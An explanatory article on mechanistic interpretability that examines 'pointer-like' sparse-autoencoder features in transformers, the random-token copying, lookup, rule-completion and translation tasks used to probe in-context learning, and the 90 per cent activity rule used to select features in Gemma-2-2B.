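# Pointer-like features in transformers: how language models copy, look up and follow patterns given in the prompt

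## What a pointer-like feature is, and the terms needed to study one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of its predictions rest on facts it absorbed in training, and others on the prompt, the text a user has supplied. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Much of the field's work concerns features, which are patterns of internal activity that appear when the text contains something recognisable, such as a city, a bridge or an error in a program. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of feature, which they call pointer-like. These features seem to appear when the model is doing a particular job, such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, whatever the words are.

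Two of their test prompts show the contrast. "The city of Paris is located in the country of" requires a fact learned in training, since "France" doesn't appear in the prompt. The other prompt is a string of random words. Early on, it contains "attorney impair georgia all berry" followed by "enlarged", and it ends with the same five words. The right continuation is "enlarged", and knowledge of the world doesn't help to predict it.

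A prompt about Paris can ask for a capital, compare tourist destinations or discuss European cities, and information about Paris is relevant in each case. In the copying prompt, every word can be replaced with another random word without changing the task. Anything inside the model that stays constant across a thousand such prompts therefore cannot be information about attorneys or berries. It is surprisingly unclear what it could be instead, and we need some terms to ask that question precisely.

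### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it is simply the original token vector plus everything the layers have written so far. For layer $\ell$,

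$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Whatever one layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them actively deletes it.

The two outputs in the sum have different roles. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) operates on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with moving information between positions. The copying prompt therefore depends on attention, because the model has to use "enlarged" at a different position from the one where it appears.

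Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what the current position needs, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that the head will move. To decide how much position $t$ should take from position $s$, the head compares a query with a key:

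$$a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. If three positions score 4, 1 and 1, their weights come out at about 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent, and the head writes a blend of the three values in those proportions into the stream at $t$. In the models at issue a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

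Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. The idea of a pointer inside a transformer depends on this separation, which lets a model represent where to look before it retrieves what is there.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these scores, called logits, as unnormalised probabilities for the next token. A final softmax turns them into probabilities.

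Copying from the prompt is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples or instructions in the prompt with no change to its weights. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more typical case. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model that has picked up the pattern continues with "slow".

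### Features, and how to remove or transplant them

The residual stream is hard to interpret directly, and single neurons are only slightly easier. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

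A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to pull those directions apart. Researchers train it to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoding step gives every dictionary entry $i$ an activation strength,

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoding step adds up the directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its strength:

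$$\bar{h} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

The weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ all come from training. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises

$$\|h-\bar{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises nonzero strengths, so most strengths end up at zero on any given token. In most recent work, a feature means one entry of the dictionary, together with its strength at each token.

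Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One responded to mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and is now the standard example of a feature with fixed content. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Hoang and colleagues use smaller dictionaries, with 65,536 entries each, that cover the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

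A dictionary entry may not be a real working part of the model. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or have no causal role. An entry's activity on suggestive examples is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it. Testing this requires intervening on the entry, usually in one of two ways.

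Ablation, or knockout, removes a component's contribution during a run so that the researcher can see how the output changes, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains. For an SAE feature $j$ this means setting $z_j$ to zero before decoding, which changes the reconstruction to

$$\hat{h} = \bar{h} - z_j\, d_j,$$

and letting the rest of the model run on the result. When Hoang and colleagues measure what one feature contributes, they compare this run with a run on the full reconstruction $\bar{h}$. The SAE's own errors then affect both runs, and only the removal differs.

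*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For example, suppose we take the internal representation that seems to hold the country when the prompt is about Tokyo and put it into the run about Paris. If the model now answers "Japan", that representation carried the country. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) observes that several papers count ablation as a form of patching. The terms are worth keeping apart because ablation tests whether the model depends on certain activations for a given prompt, while patching tests what information those activations carry.

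### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues borrow their analogy from programming. A value is a piece of content, such as the number 2. A pointer is a record of where content is kept, and following it to the content is called dereferencing. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) gives an example with the three assignments $w = j$, $j = k$ and $k = 2$. To find $w$, one goes to $j$, then to $k$, then to 2. If the last assignment becomes $k = 7$, the same steps lead to 7. Because the procedure does not depend on the content, ordinary computers do not need a separate routine for every possible input.

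Hoang and colleagues sort features by what stays constant about their role across prompts. A value-like feature represents a piece of information that depends little on context. Their example is a feature for Paris, which matters whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares places to visit. A feature is pointer-like if it supports the same function across prompts while each prompt supplies the values. For example, a copying feature would help copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

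Many tasks need both the prompt and knowledge from training. When a prompt lists English words with their German equivalents and ends with "apple", the examples supply the pattern, but "Apfel" has to come from training. Hoang and colleagues treat this translation task as a hybrid.

In the decoding equation, the direction $d_j$ is fixed, so feature $j$ adds the same direction to the reconstruction whenever it is active, and only the strength varies. This is natural for a Paris feature but puzzling for a copying feature, which would have to raise the logit of "apple" in one place and of "car" in another with the same contribution, apart from its strength. It can do so only if later layers combine that contribution with something else, for instance by using it to help form a query that matches different keys in different prompts. The word to be copied has to reach the output by a route other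 than the feature.

The pointer-like role also does not fit easily into the usual definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation predicts, and causally matters to, the presence of a concept, and a concept as a reusable unit of information. They allow for concepts that have no human name, so "copying is under way" might qualify. But a feature that registers that copying is under way differs from one that helps carry it out, and a definition that covers both does not distinguish them.

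### Two senses of "pointer"

The word "pointer" was already in use in this field by 2016, when *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* built on pointer networks, which answer by selecting the input word with the highest attention score. Pointing is built into the architecture of those networks, so nobody has to search for it. An ordinary transformer would have to learn a pointer, and recent papers use the name for two quite different things.

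In the loose sense, used by Hoang and colleagues, a feature is a pointer if it supports the same operation as the content changes. This definition concerns only what the feature can be used for.

The strict sense requires a stored reference, an internal code for where or what to fetch, which the model later follows to get the content. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in which the model makes two copies of some identifying information. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream next to the content, which the paper calls the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token, where the model will need the payload. The pointer forms a query that matches a key formed by the address, and an attention head then brings the payload to the later token. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also uses "pointer" strictly,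 for a code that originates in an item and leads back to it.

If a feature is a pointer in the strict sense, replacing it while leaving all the content unchanged should make the model fetch a different item from the same text.

A feature can be a pointer in the loose sense and still fail this test. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 17-line programs, made of assignments like those above, in which the answer was always a digit. For the first 800 training steps it was right about 12 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing among ten digits would achieve. It had learned that a number comes next, but not which one. Imagine a feature in such a model that signals only that a number comes next. (This feature is hypothetical, since Wu and colleagues infer this stage from the model's predictions and do not isolate a feature for it.) It would be active at the end of every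 program, whatever the variables and digits. It would contribute to every correct answer by making digits more likely than letters, and removing it could well lower accuracy. It would count as a pointer in the loose sense because it supports one operation on changing content, but it would fail the test because it doesn't refer to anything the model could look up.

A model could also contain many pointers in the strict sense while the features called pointer-like do some other job. A stored reference has to differ between prompts that require different items. If one story calls for the first drink mentioned and another for the second, the model needs different codes for "first" and "second" to choose correctly. A feature that is equally active on every prompt is therefore a poor candidate for the part of the code that determines the choice. Hoang and colleagues select features that are active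 on nearly all the correctly answered prompts of a task, which favours features that stay constant. References might instead be spread over several features, each active only part of the time, and this rule would miss all of them.

### What else such a feature could be

A feature that is reliably active when a model copies a word or applies a rule correctly has at least four possible explanations. It may carry a reference in the strict sense. It may instead trigger the operation without identifying the item. Kharlapenko and colleagues found features in Gemma-1 2B, another small Google model, with the timing one would expect of a trigger. These "task-execution features" are most active on the token just before the answer. In the phrase "hot and cold", a feature for opposites is active on "and". In prompts that use arrows, about 90 per cent of these features' total activation fell on the arrows.

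The feature may instead mark the task or the format. Kharlapenko and colleagues also describe "task-detection features", which become active earlier in the prompt, where an example has just been completed. Disabling these also disabled the execution features, so a marker can be causally important without doing any of the copying itself. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features they selected may reflect the structure of the input, its formatting or the type of output.

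The most mundane explanation is that the feature does a general job that isn't specific to copying. Many SAE features are active on 10 to 50 per cent of all tokens, although SAEs are meant to learn mostly features that are rarely active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined these features in Gemma 2 2B, the model that Hoang and colleagues use. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence or of the whole text. Others help regulate how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They are unlikely to be accidents of SAE training, because new SAEs learned far fewer of them after the researchers removed the directions these features span from the model's activations. Such a feature would be active in copying prompts because it is active on nearly all kinds of text, and removing it could damage copying along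 with much else.

Steady activity on correct answers does little to decide among triggers, markers and general machinery, since all of them would show it. A loss of accuracy after removal is compatible with all four explanations. More telling evidence would look like this:

| Explanation | Role in the copying prompt | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a reference | Encodes which earlier item to fetch | Patching it in from another prompt makes the model fetch a different item from the same text |
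| Triggers an operation | Sets off the copying, while other parts of the model identify the item | Adding it to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task |
| Marks the task or format | Registers a repeated list, or that a single word is due | Its activity follows the template or the type of answer, even when the operation changes |
| General machinery | Supports the prediction of almost any text | It is as active, and its removal as damaging, on prompts that involve no copying |

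These tests can still mislead. If a trigger depends on a marker, as the results of Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest, adding the marker alone may start the task. A selected set may also contain several kinds of feature, in which case removing the whole set measures only their combined effect.

Some features may not fit any row of the table. Among the very active features, Sun and colleagues found pairs that point in opposite directions and whose meaning appears to change from text to text. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one side of the pair while the model was writing, then had a second language model judge which of the two ideas the continuation resembled. The verdict was "unclear" in about 4 per cent of cases when the examples used for comparison came from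 the same document, and in 71 per cent when they came from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions act as registers, fixed slots that hold whatever idea is current, though they cannot rule out a general property too abstract to name. A register has no fixed content, so it is not value-like. It would also hold its content directly rather than fetch it from elsewhere, so it would not be a pointer in the strict sense either.

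## Behavioural tests: copying, lookup and rule completion with random and invented words

To study how a model carries out an operation, a researcher needs prompts that the model can answer only by performing that operation. Ordinary test questions are poor for this purpose because the model may have read the question and its answer during training, and models train on so much text that nobody can fully rule this out. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of contamination levels between 1 and 45 per cent across widely used benchmarks.

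Random words remove most of this difficulty. Five words drawn from a list of 10,000 can form $10^{20}$ sequences, and a training text of ten trillion tokens can contain at most one in ten million of them. If a prompt starts with such a sequence, the model almost certainly didn't see it in training, so if it gives the right continuation, it must have taken it from the prompt. Invented words such as "storpist" serve the same purpose in sentences with normal grammar. With either kind of word, the model may well have learned to copy during training, because real text repeats itself, but it can't have learned then that "enlarged" comes after "berry".

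### The four tasks

Hoang and colleagues use four tasks in which the prompt sets the pattern. The "attorney impair georgia all berry" prompt belongs to Literal Sequence Copying, a task they took from Niu and colleagues. The model has to find the earlier occurrence of the words it has just read and output whatever came next. If "berry" occurs only once before, the model can find the answer from that word alone, without the other four words of the pattern.

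Word Content, from the same source, is closer to classification. In one example, the prompt pairs the trigger words "produce" and "smell" with the label "find", and "names" and "drop" with the label "our". The query is "agreed age miscellaneous reduced might meantime force smell produce", and the answer is "find". Seven of the nine words are distractors, and the triggers come in a different order from before, so continuing a repeated string won't work. The model has to pick out the triggers and look up their label. With only two labels, though, a model that recognised only that a label should come next and picked one at random would be right half the time without any lookup.

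The third task has a longer history. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a dataset called PrOntoQA to test whether language models reason or just retrieve what they already know. Their program generates a small hierarchy of concepts, writes it out in sentences and adds a true-or-false question about an individual. For example, given that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous, is it true that Fae is not herbivorous? To answer, the model needs only one rule of deduction, modus ponens (if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore), which it must apply one, three or five times.

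Some versions of PrOntoQA use invented concepts such as "wumpus". Others use real concepts, arranged in hierarchies that are either true or random, and the random ones can include false statements such as "All mammals are cats". The strongest model that Saparov and He tested, a 2022 version of InstructGPT, did much better on the true hierarchies than on the invented or false ones. Its accuracy fell to chance on five-step proofs with invented names when the sentences were given in the reverse order of the proof. With true statements, its accuracy did not fall when the proofs went from three steps to five, because the model could use its knowledge of the world to skip steps.

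Hoang and colleagues keep the invented words but set a much easier problem. A demonstration reads "Sam is a storpist. Every storpist is a stopin. Sam is a", and its answer is "stopin". After several demonstrations, the query is "Siomdu is a storpist. Every storpist is a", and the answer is again "stopin". The model only has to retrieve the word that the prompt has associated with "storpist", without deducing anything about Siomdu. Since the demonstration contains the sentence "Every storpist is a stopin", the model could do this much as in the first task. Success shows that a model can look up an association in the prompt, but not that it can reason with rules.

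Token Translation is the hybrid task, since the model needs both the prompt's examples and vocabulary from training. Each example gives an English word and then its German equivalent, such as "chair" and "Stuhl", and this shared relation and format is the schema. When the last English word is "apple", the correct answer is "Apfel", but it would be "pomme" if the examples were in French. A model can fail either requirement separately. If it answers "pomme" to the German prompt, it has recalled a translation but not followed the schema. An answer of "Birne", which means "pear", follows the schema but is the wrong word.

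Translation is also an imperfect test, because some words are spelled the same in both languages. Niu and colleagues' French word list includes "table", "train" and "orange", which a model could translate correctly by repeating the English word.

### How well models do

Hoang and colleagues keep only prompts that Gemma-2-2B answers correctly, since they want to find features that are active when the model succeeds, so we can't learn from their selection how often it succeeds. Niu and colleagues measured success rates for ten models from the openly released Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four Llama models from Meta. They ran 1,000 examples for each task and counted an answer as correct if the target was the model's top prediction.

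Their suite includes two more tasks with random tokens. In copying with gaps, random words interrupt the pattern and differ between its two occurrences. A prompt might contain "Category 40 ids Garlic right node struction" and end with "Category 40 ids total Content node". The answer is "struction" (some tokens are only pieces of words). In Word Index, each demonstration lists a few words and then repeats the one at a fixed position. After "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane", the answer for "total mark Yolk" is "mark".

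The table gives some of their results, as percentages of correct answers. In the copying rows, ten random words separate the two occurrences of the pattern. The Word Content rows use two labels with two trigger words each.

| Task and setting | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ten-word pattern | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Copying, one-word pattern | 69.4 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
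| Copying, ten-word pattern, gap of five | 64.9 | 84.4 | 97.3 |
| Copying, ten-word pattern, gap of ten | 45.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Word Content, no distractors | 97.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Word Content, ten distractors | 65.7 | 66.9 | 71.8 |
| Word Index, first of four words | 61.9 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Word Index, second of four | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Word Index, third of four | 23.3 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Word Index, last of four | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |

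Every model with more than 400 million parameters does plain copying almost perfectly when the pattern is reasonably long. The three smallest models, with 14 to 70 million parameters, score below 5 per cent on ten-word patterns, which is no better than picking one of the prompt's words at random.

Adding a gap lowers the largest Pythia model's score from 99.9 to 70.7 per cent. This is surprising at first, because the word just before the answer is still the same both times ("node" in the example). A model that simply looked for the earlier "node" and took the next word would be unaffected. Shortening the pattern to one word also lowers performance, although one matching word should be enough there too.

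Extra clues also help in Word Content. With two labels and ten distractors, the largest Pythia model scores 60.0 per cent with one trigger word per label and 75.9 per cent with five. These figures contradict Niu and colleagues' description of additional triggers as making the task harder. The models seem to add up evidence for a match rather than simply check whether there is one.

Some of these failures may occur because the model doesn't start copying, not because it can't find the right word. A single repeated word is weak evidence that a passage is about to repeat, because words often recur in normal text. The clearest sign of this comes from comparing the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further to follow instructions. On one-word patterns with 20 random words in between, the base version scores 89.9 per cent and the instruction-tuned version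 30.9 per cent. On ten-word patterns with the same spacing, both score at least 99.9 per cent. The instruction-tuned version can still copy, so the extra training more likely changed the conditions under which it does so. A pointer-like feature that is essential on these prompts could therefore be triggering copying rather than finding the word to copy.

In Word Content, guessing between the two labels would score 50 per cent. The largest Pythia model scores 98.6 per cent with one distractor, 95.0 with two, 82.3 with five and 66.9 with ten. The ten-distractor score is modestly better than guessing.

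On Word Index, accuracy follows a U shape, high for the first and last words of the list and low in between. With four words, the largest Pythia model scores 22.4 and 29.7 per cent on the middle two, close to the 25 per cent expected from a random pick. With 20 words, it scores 90.3 per cent on the last and 5.0 per cent on the eleventh, which is the rate for a random pick from the list. In the middle positions, the model behaves as if it were choosing a word from the list at random. The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on programs behaved similarly with digits at one stage of its training.

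The first and last words in the list may be easier because they have landmarks. The last word comes directly before the arrow and the first comes right after the previous example, so a model could find either without tracking positions. If so, a good score on these words is only weak evidence that the model can refer to an item by its number.

### Memorization or algorithm

These results bear on a dispute about how in-context learning works. Golchin and colleagues (2024) found that when examples in the prompt improved a model's performance, that performance correlated closely with how much of the test material the model had memorized. Olsson and colleagues (2022), however, argued that transformers learn a general procedure for continuing repeated patterns, which works "regardless of what A and B are", where A and B stand for any two tokens.

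Niu and colleagues reject both memorization and a symbolic algorithm as complete explanations. Memorization cannot fully explain near-perfect copying of random tokens, although they accept that it may explain many results on standard benchmarks. A symbolic algorithm follows its rules whatever the symbols are, and they cite as evidence against this account the effects of task settings and, above all, of rare tokens.

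Counting how often each token occurs in a model's training text would take a lot of computation, and for Llama the text isn't public. The researchers therefore used a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a stand-in. The software that builds these vocabularies starts by merging the most common sequences of characters, so tokens with low numbers tend to be more frequent. The researchers divided the Pythia vocabulary into blocks of 1,000 tokens and measured copying accuracy on ten-token patterns drawn from each block.

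Accuracy declined as token numbers rose. The correlation was about −0.70 for the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 for the largest. For the Llama models, it ranged from −0.63 to −0.94 within the regular part of the vocabulary. The gap between common and rare tokens doesn't seem to disappear with scale, since it's about the same size in small and large models. It shrinks early in training but levels off at around 20,000 steps out of 143,000. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of general pattern matching and dependence on the statistics of the training text, rather than memorization or a symbolic algorithm.

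The evidence for a dependence on token type is good, but the correlation measures how regular the decline is, not how steep. A fall from 100 to 99 per cent in even steps would give a correlation of −1. Frequency may also not be the only cause. The common whole words that Niu and colleagues used for comparison gave better results than every block of the vocabulary, even those with the most frequent tokens. The blocks also contain word fragments, and a string of random fragments may resemble ordinary text less than a string of random words does.

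Their conclusion also depends on what counts as an algorithm. An ordinary computer follows a pointer equally well whatever is stored at the other end, and the results rule out a mechanism as reliable as that. But a pointer in a transformer would have to work through attention, where matches come in degrees. Suppose a head has to find one position among 20, and the other 19 all score 0. If the right position scores 8, the softmax gives it more than 99 per cent of the attention weight. At a score of 4 it gets 74 per cent, and at 2 only 28 per cent. A model gets less training on rare tokens, so their queries and keys may match less strongly. The head would then fail more often on rare tokens, even though it was carrying out the same operation with the same learned weights.

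Rarity could also cause errors at the output, after the pointer has successfully looked up the right content. Rare tokens are seldom the right continuation, so a model may learn to give them low logits by default. Copying would then have to raise a rare token's logit by more to make it the top prediction.

A model that does worse on rare tokens could thus still be using an imperfect pointer mechanism. But the weaker performance is hardly evidence for one, since a model that relied on a mix of learned associations would also do worse on tokens it had rarely seen. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires looking inside the model.

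In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can complete patterns made of random tokens. Each prompt contains two examples of a pattern such as ABA and the start of a third. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "cup moon cup", the model should complete "chair dog" with "chair". If the examples followed the pattern ABB instead, the answer would be "dog". Llama3-70B was right 95 per cent of the time with random tokens, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two words at random.

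Yang and colleagues transplanted activations and disabled attention heads, and found evidence for a three-step process in which the model represents the role of each word in the pattern, predicts which role comes next, and fetches the word that fills it. They liken the last step to dereferencing a pointer. The internal codes for the roles also contained some information about the particular words, so they conclude that the model only approximates symbol processing. They suggest that this may explain why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

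They didn't test whether the leftover information causes errors, or whether the mechanism works less well with rare tokens, so this is only a possible explanation for the copying results. Still, it weakens the argument that if performance depends on the tokens, there is no symbolic mechanism, because a model's internal codes can mostly represent roles and still be affected by which tokens fill those roles.

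The poor scores in the middle of Word Index lists are harder to explain this way. The words are common, and a slightly blurred match should still do better than a random guess. The accuracy scores fit two explanations equally well: the models may have no usable code for "second in the list", or they may have one but be unable to infer from the demonstrations that the second word is the correct answer.

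### Same answer, different method

Saparov and He could partly check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning, because their models wrote out each step before answering. They found that final-answer accuracy was a poor guide to how many proofs met the strictest standard. Accuracy matched the number of accepted proofs much better when they also accepted proofs that skipped steps or used an additional rule of deduction. In Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the model answers with a single token, so there are no written steps to check.

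Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that language models have two sets of attention heads that copy in parallel, one token by token and the other in whole words. When the researchers disabled the token-by-token heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. These heads are vital for copying nonsense strings, while the whole-word heads handle tasks such as translating words. A test built from random tokens may therefore mainly measure token-by-token copying, while a test built from real words may involve both routes.

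A model's architecture can also change how it copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses repeated random sequences to compare ordinary transformers with transformers that have an extra component built for copying. It counts induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. At a sequence length of 128, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the models with the copying component had only 4 and copied better. Both kinds of model can continue a repeated string of random words correctly, so the continuation doesn't show which component found the next word.

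## Selecting features by their activity on correctly answered prompts

An SAE for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B can have tens of thousands of features, so a researcher looking for the ones involved in copying first has to narrow the list. Hoang and colleagues keep the features that are active almost every time the model answers correctly. Their later results on pointer-like features all concern features that pass this test, so it matters whether features unrelated to copying could also pass it.

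### The rule

The researchers use three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of the model's 26, each with 65,536 features, to check whether the results depend on how an SAE keeps most of its features inactive. The ReLU SAE penalizes nonzero strengths. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. It also consists of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest dictionary has few features, so they tend to be general.

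For each of the four tasks (copying a sequence, looking up a label, completing a rule and translating a word), the researchers collect 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families of 50. The prompts in a family share a template, a set of demonstrations or a mapping, and differ only in the query. For example, every prompt in a translation family might give the German for "chair" and "ring", then ask for the German for a different third word. The researchers keep a prompt only if its answer is a single token that Gemma-2-2B predicts correctly.

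They then look at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer, and count a feature as active if its strength is above zero. Let $a_{f,q}$ be 1 if the feature is active on query $q$ of family $f$, and 0 otherwise. The feature passes if

$$\sum_{f,q} a_{f,q} \ge 45{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_q a_{f,q} \ge 45 \ \text{ in at least 900 families.}$$

A feature must be active on at least 90 per cent of all prompts, and on at least 90 per cent of the queries in at least 90 per cent of the families.

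Suppose one feature is active on 49 of the 50 queries in each of 950 families, and on 20 of the 50 in each of the other 50 families. It is active on 47,550 prompts, or 95.1 per cent, and 950 families reach the threshold of 45 queries, so it passes. A second feature is active on all 50 queries in each of 850 families and on 40 in each of the other 150. It is active on more prompts than the first, 48,500 or 97 per cent, but it fails because only 850 families reach the threshold. The second condition is meant to exclude features whose activity depends on the particular words or demonstrations in a family.

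To pass this condition, a feature whose activity is spread evenly has to be active on about 94 per cent of prompts. A feature that is active on a random 90 per cent of prompts will, by chance, be active on fewer than 45 prompts in about 38 per cent of families.

A feature that signals one of the two labels in a lookup task would be active on only about half the prompts, so it would not be selected even if the model relied on it heavily.

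### How many features pass

Very few features meet both conditions. The table also gives the number of country features, which Hoang and colleagues select by another method and use as their value-like comparison.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word Content (lookup) | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA (rule completion) | 78 | 22 | 20 |
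| Token Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| Country of a city (other method) | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Among the four tasks, copying has the fewest features and rule completion the most, whichever SAE is used. This may be partly because of how the prompts end. In the examples that Hoang and colleagues print, rule-completion prompts end with "A:" and translation prompts with "German:", but copying prompts end with a random word. A feature that responds to a colon would be active on every rule-completion and translation prompt but on almost no copying prompts.

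Hoang and colleagues point out that these counts are hard to compare across the three kinds of SAE, because the SAEs differ in how many features they activate. In a TopK SAE that keeps $k$ features at each token, the features' rates of activity add up to at most $k$, so no more than $k/0.9$ features can be active on 90 per cent of prompts. For instance, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used TopK SAEs with $k = 32$, and at most 35 features of such an SAE could pass for any one task. A ReLU SAE has no fixed limit, and even a tiny positive strength counts as activity, which may be why it has the most features for three of the four tasks.

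### Overlap between the tasks

If some features help with in-context learning in general, they should be selected for several tasks. Hoang and colleagues measure the overlap between tasks by intersection over union, the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. With the TopK SAE, the largest overlap is 0.40, between copying and lookup. With the Matryoshka SAE, lookup has an overlap of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with rule completion. With the ReLU SAE, the largest overlap is 0.13, between lookup and rule completion.

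The number of shared features can be worked out from each ratio and the sizes of the sets. The ratio of 0.40 means that four of the five copying features are also among the nine lookup features. The two Matryoshka ratios each correspond to eight shared features. The ReLU ratio of 0.13 corresponds to twelve, nearly half of the 25 lookup features.

The ReLU ratio is low partly because the other set has 78 features. Even if that set included all five ReLU copying features, the ratio would be only 0.06. As a share of the smaller set, the overlap is 80 per cent for TopK, 57 per cent for both Matryoshka pairs and 48 per cent for ReLU. The ReLU SAE still has less overlap, as Hoang and colleagues conclude, but the difference is smaller than in their figures.

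They think the shared features may support computations common to in-context learning. The overlap is certainly too large to be a coincidence, since two sets of five and nine features drawn at random from 65,536 would almost never have even one in common. But features that are active on nearly all text could also produce an overlap. If an SAE has a dozen of them, they will meet the selection criterion for every task, whether or not they have anything to do with copying or lookup.

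### Why none of the country features are among them

None of the features selected for the four tasks is a country feature in any of the three SAEs. Hoang and colleagues used different methods to select the two groups, and that alone could produce this result, so it doesn't establish that the model has separate features for operations and for facts.

The country features come from RAVEL, a dataset of questions about the attributes of things such as cities. The method takes a pair of prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Tokyo, and mixes their feature strengths:

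$$z_i = (1-m_i)\, z_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\, z_i^{\text{Tokyo}}.$$

The mask $m_i$ determines whether feature $i$ has its Paris strength or its Tokyo strength. Training adjusts the masks so that the model gives Paris's country as Japan but still gives the right answers about Paris's other attributes, such as its language. The features whose masks are on after training are the country features.

The aim is to find the smallest set that will do this, but the sets are large. In the ReLU SAE, the country features make up a fifth of the dictionary. Many country features are also rarely active. About 40 per cent of those in the ReLU SAE, and more than half of those in the other two SAEs, had fewer than eight prompts on which the researchers could measure an effect. These features may remain in the sets because a feature's mask makes no difference to the answer when the feature is inactive for both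 cities, so training does little to switch it off.

Swapping a feature changes nothing if it has the same strength for Paris and Tokyo, so the masks select features whose strength differs between the two cities. The 90 per cent rule favours features that stay active when the words of the prompt change. Many of these probably have similar strengths for Paris and Tokyo, in which case the masks would leave them out. We should therefore expect little overlap between the two sets of features, even if the model makes no distinction between facts and operations.

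For the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the lack of overlap is unremarkable, because a random set the size of either SAE's rule-completion set would contain only about one country feature on average. The ReLU result does need an explanation. A random set of 78 ReLU features would contain about 15 country features, and the probability that it would contain none is less than one in ten million. The difference between the methods could well explain this result.

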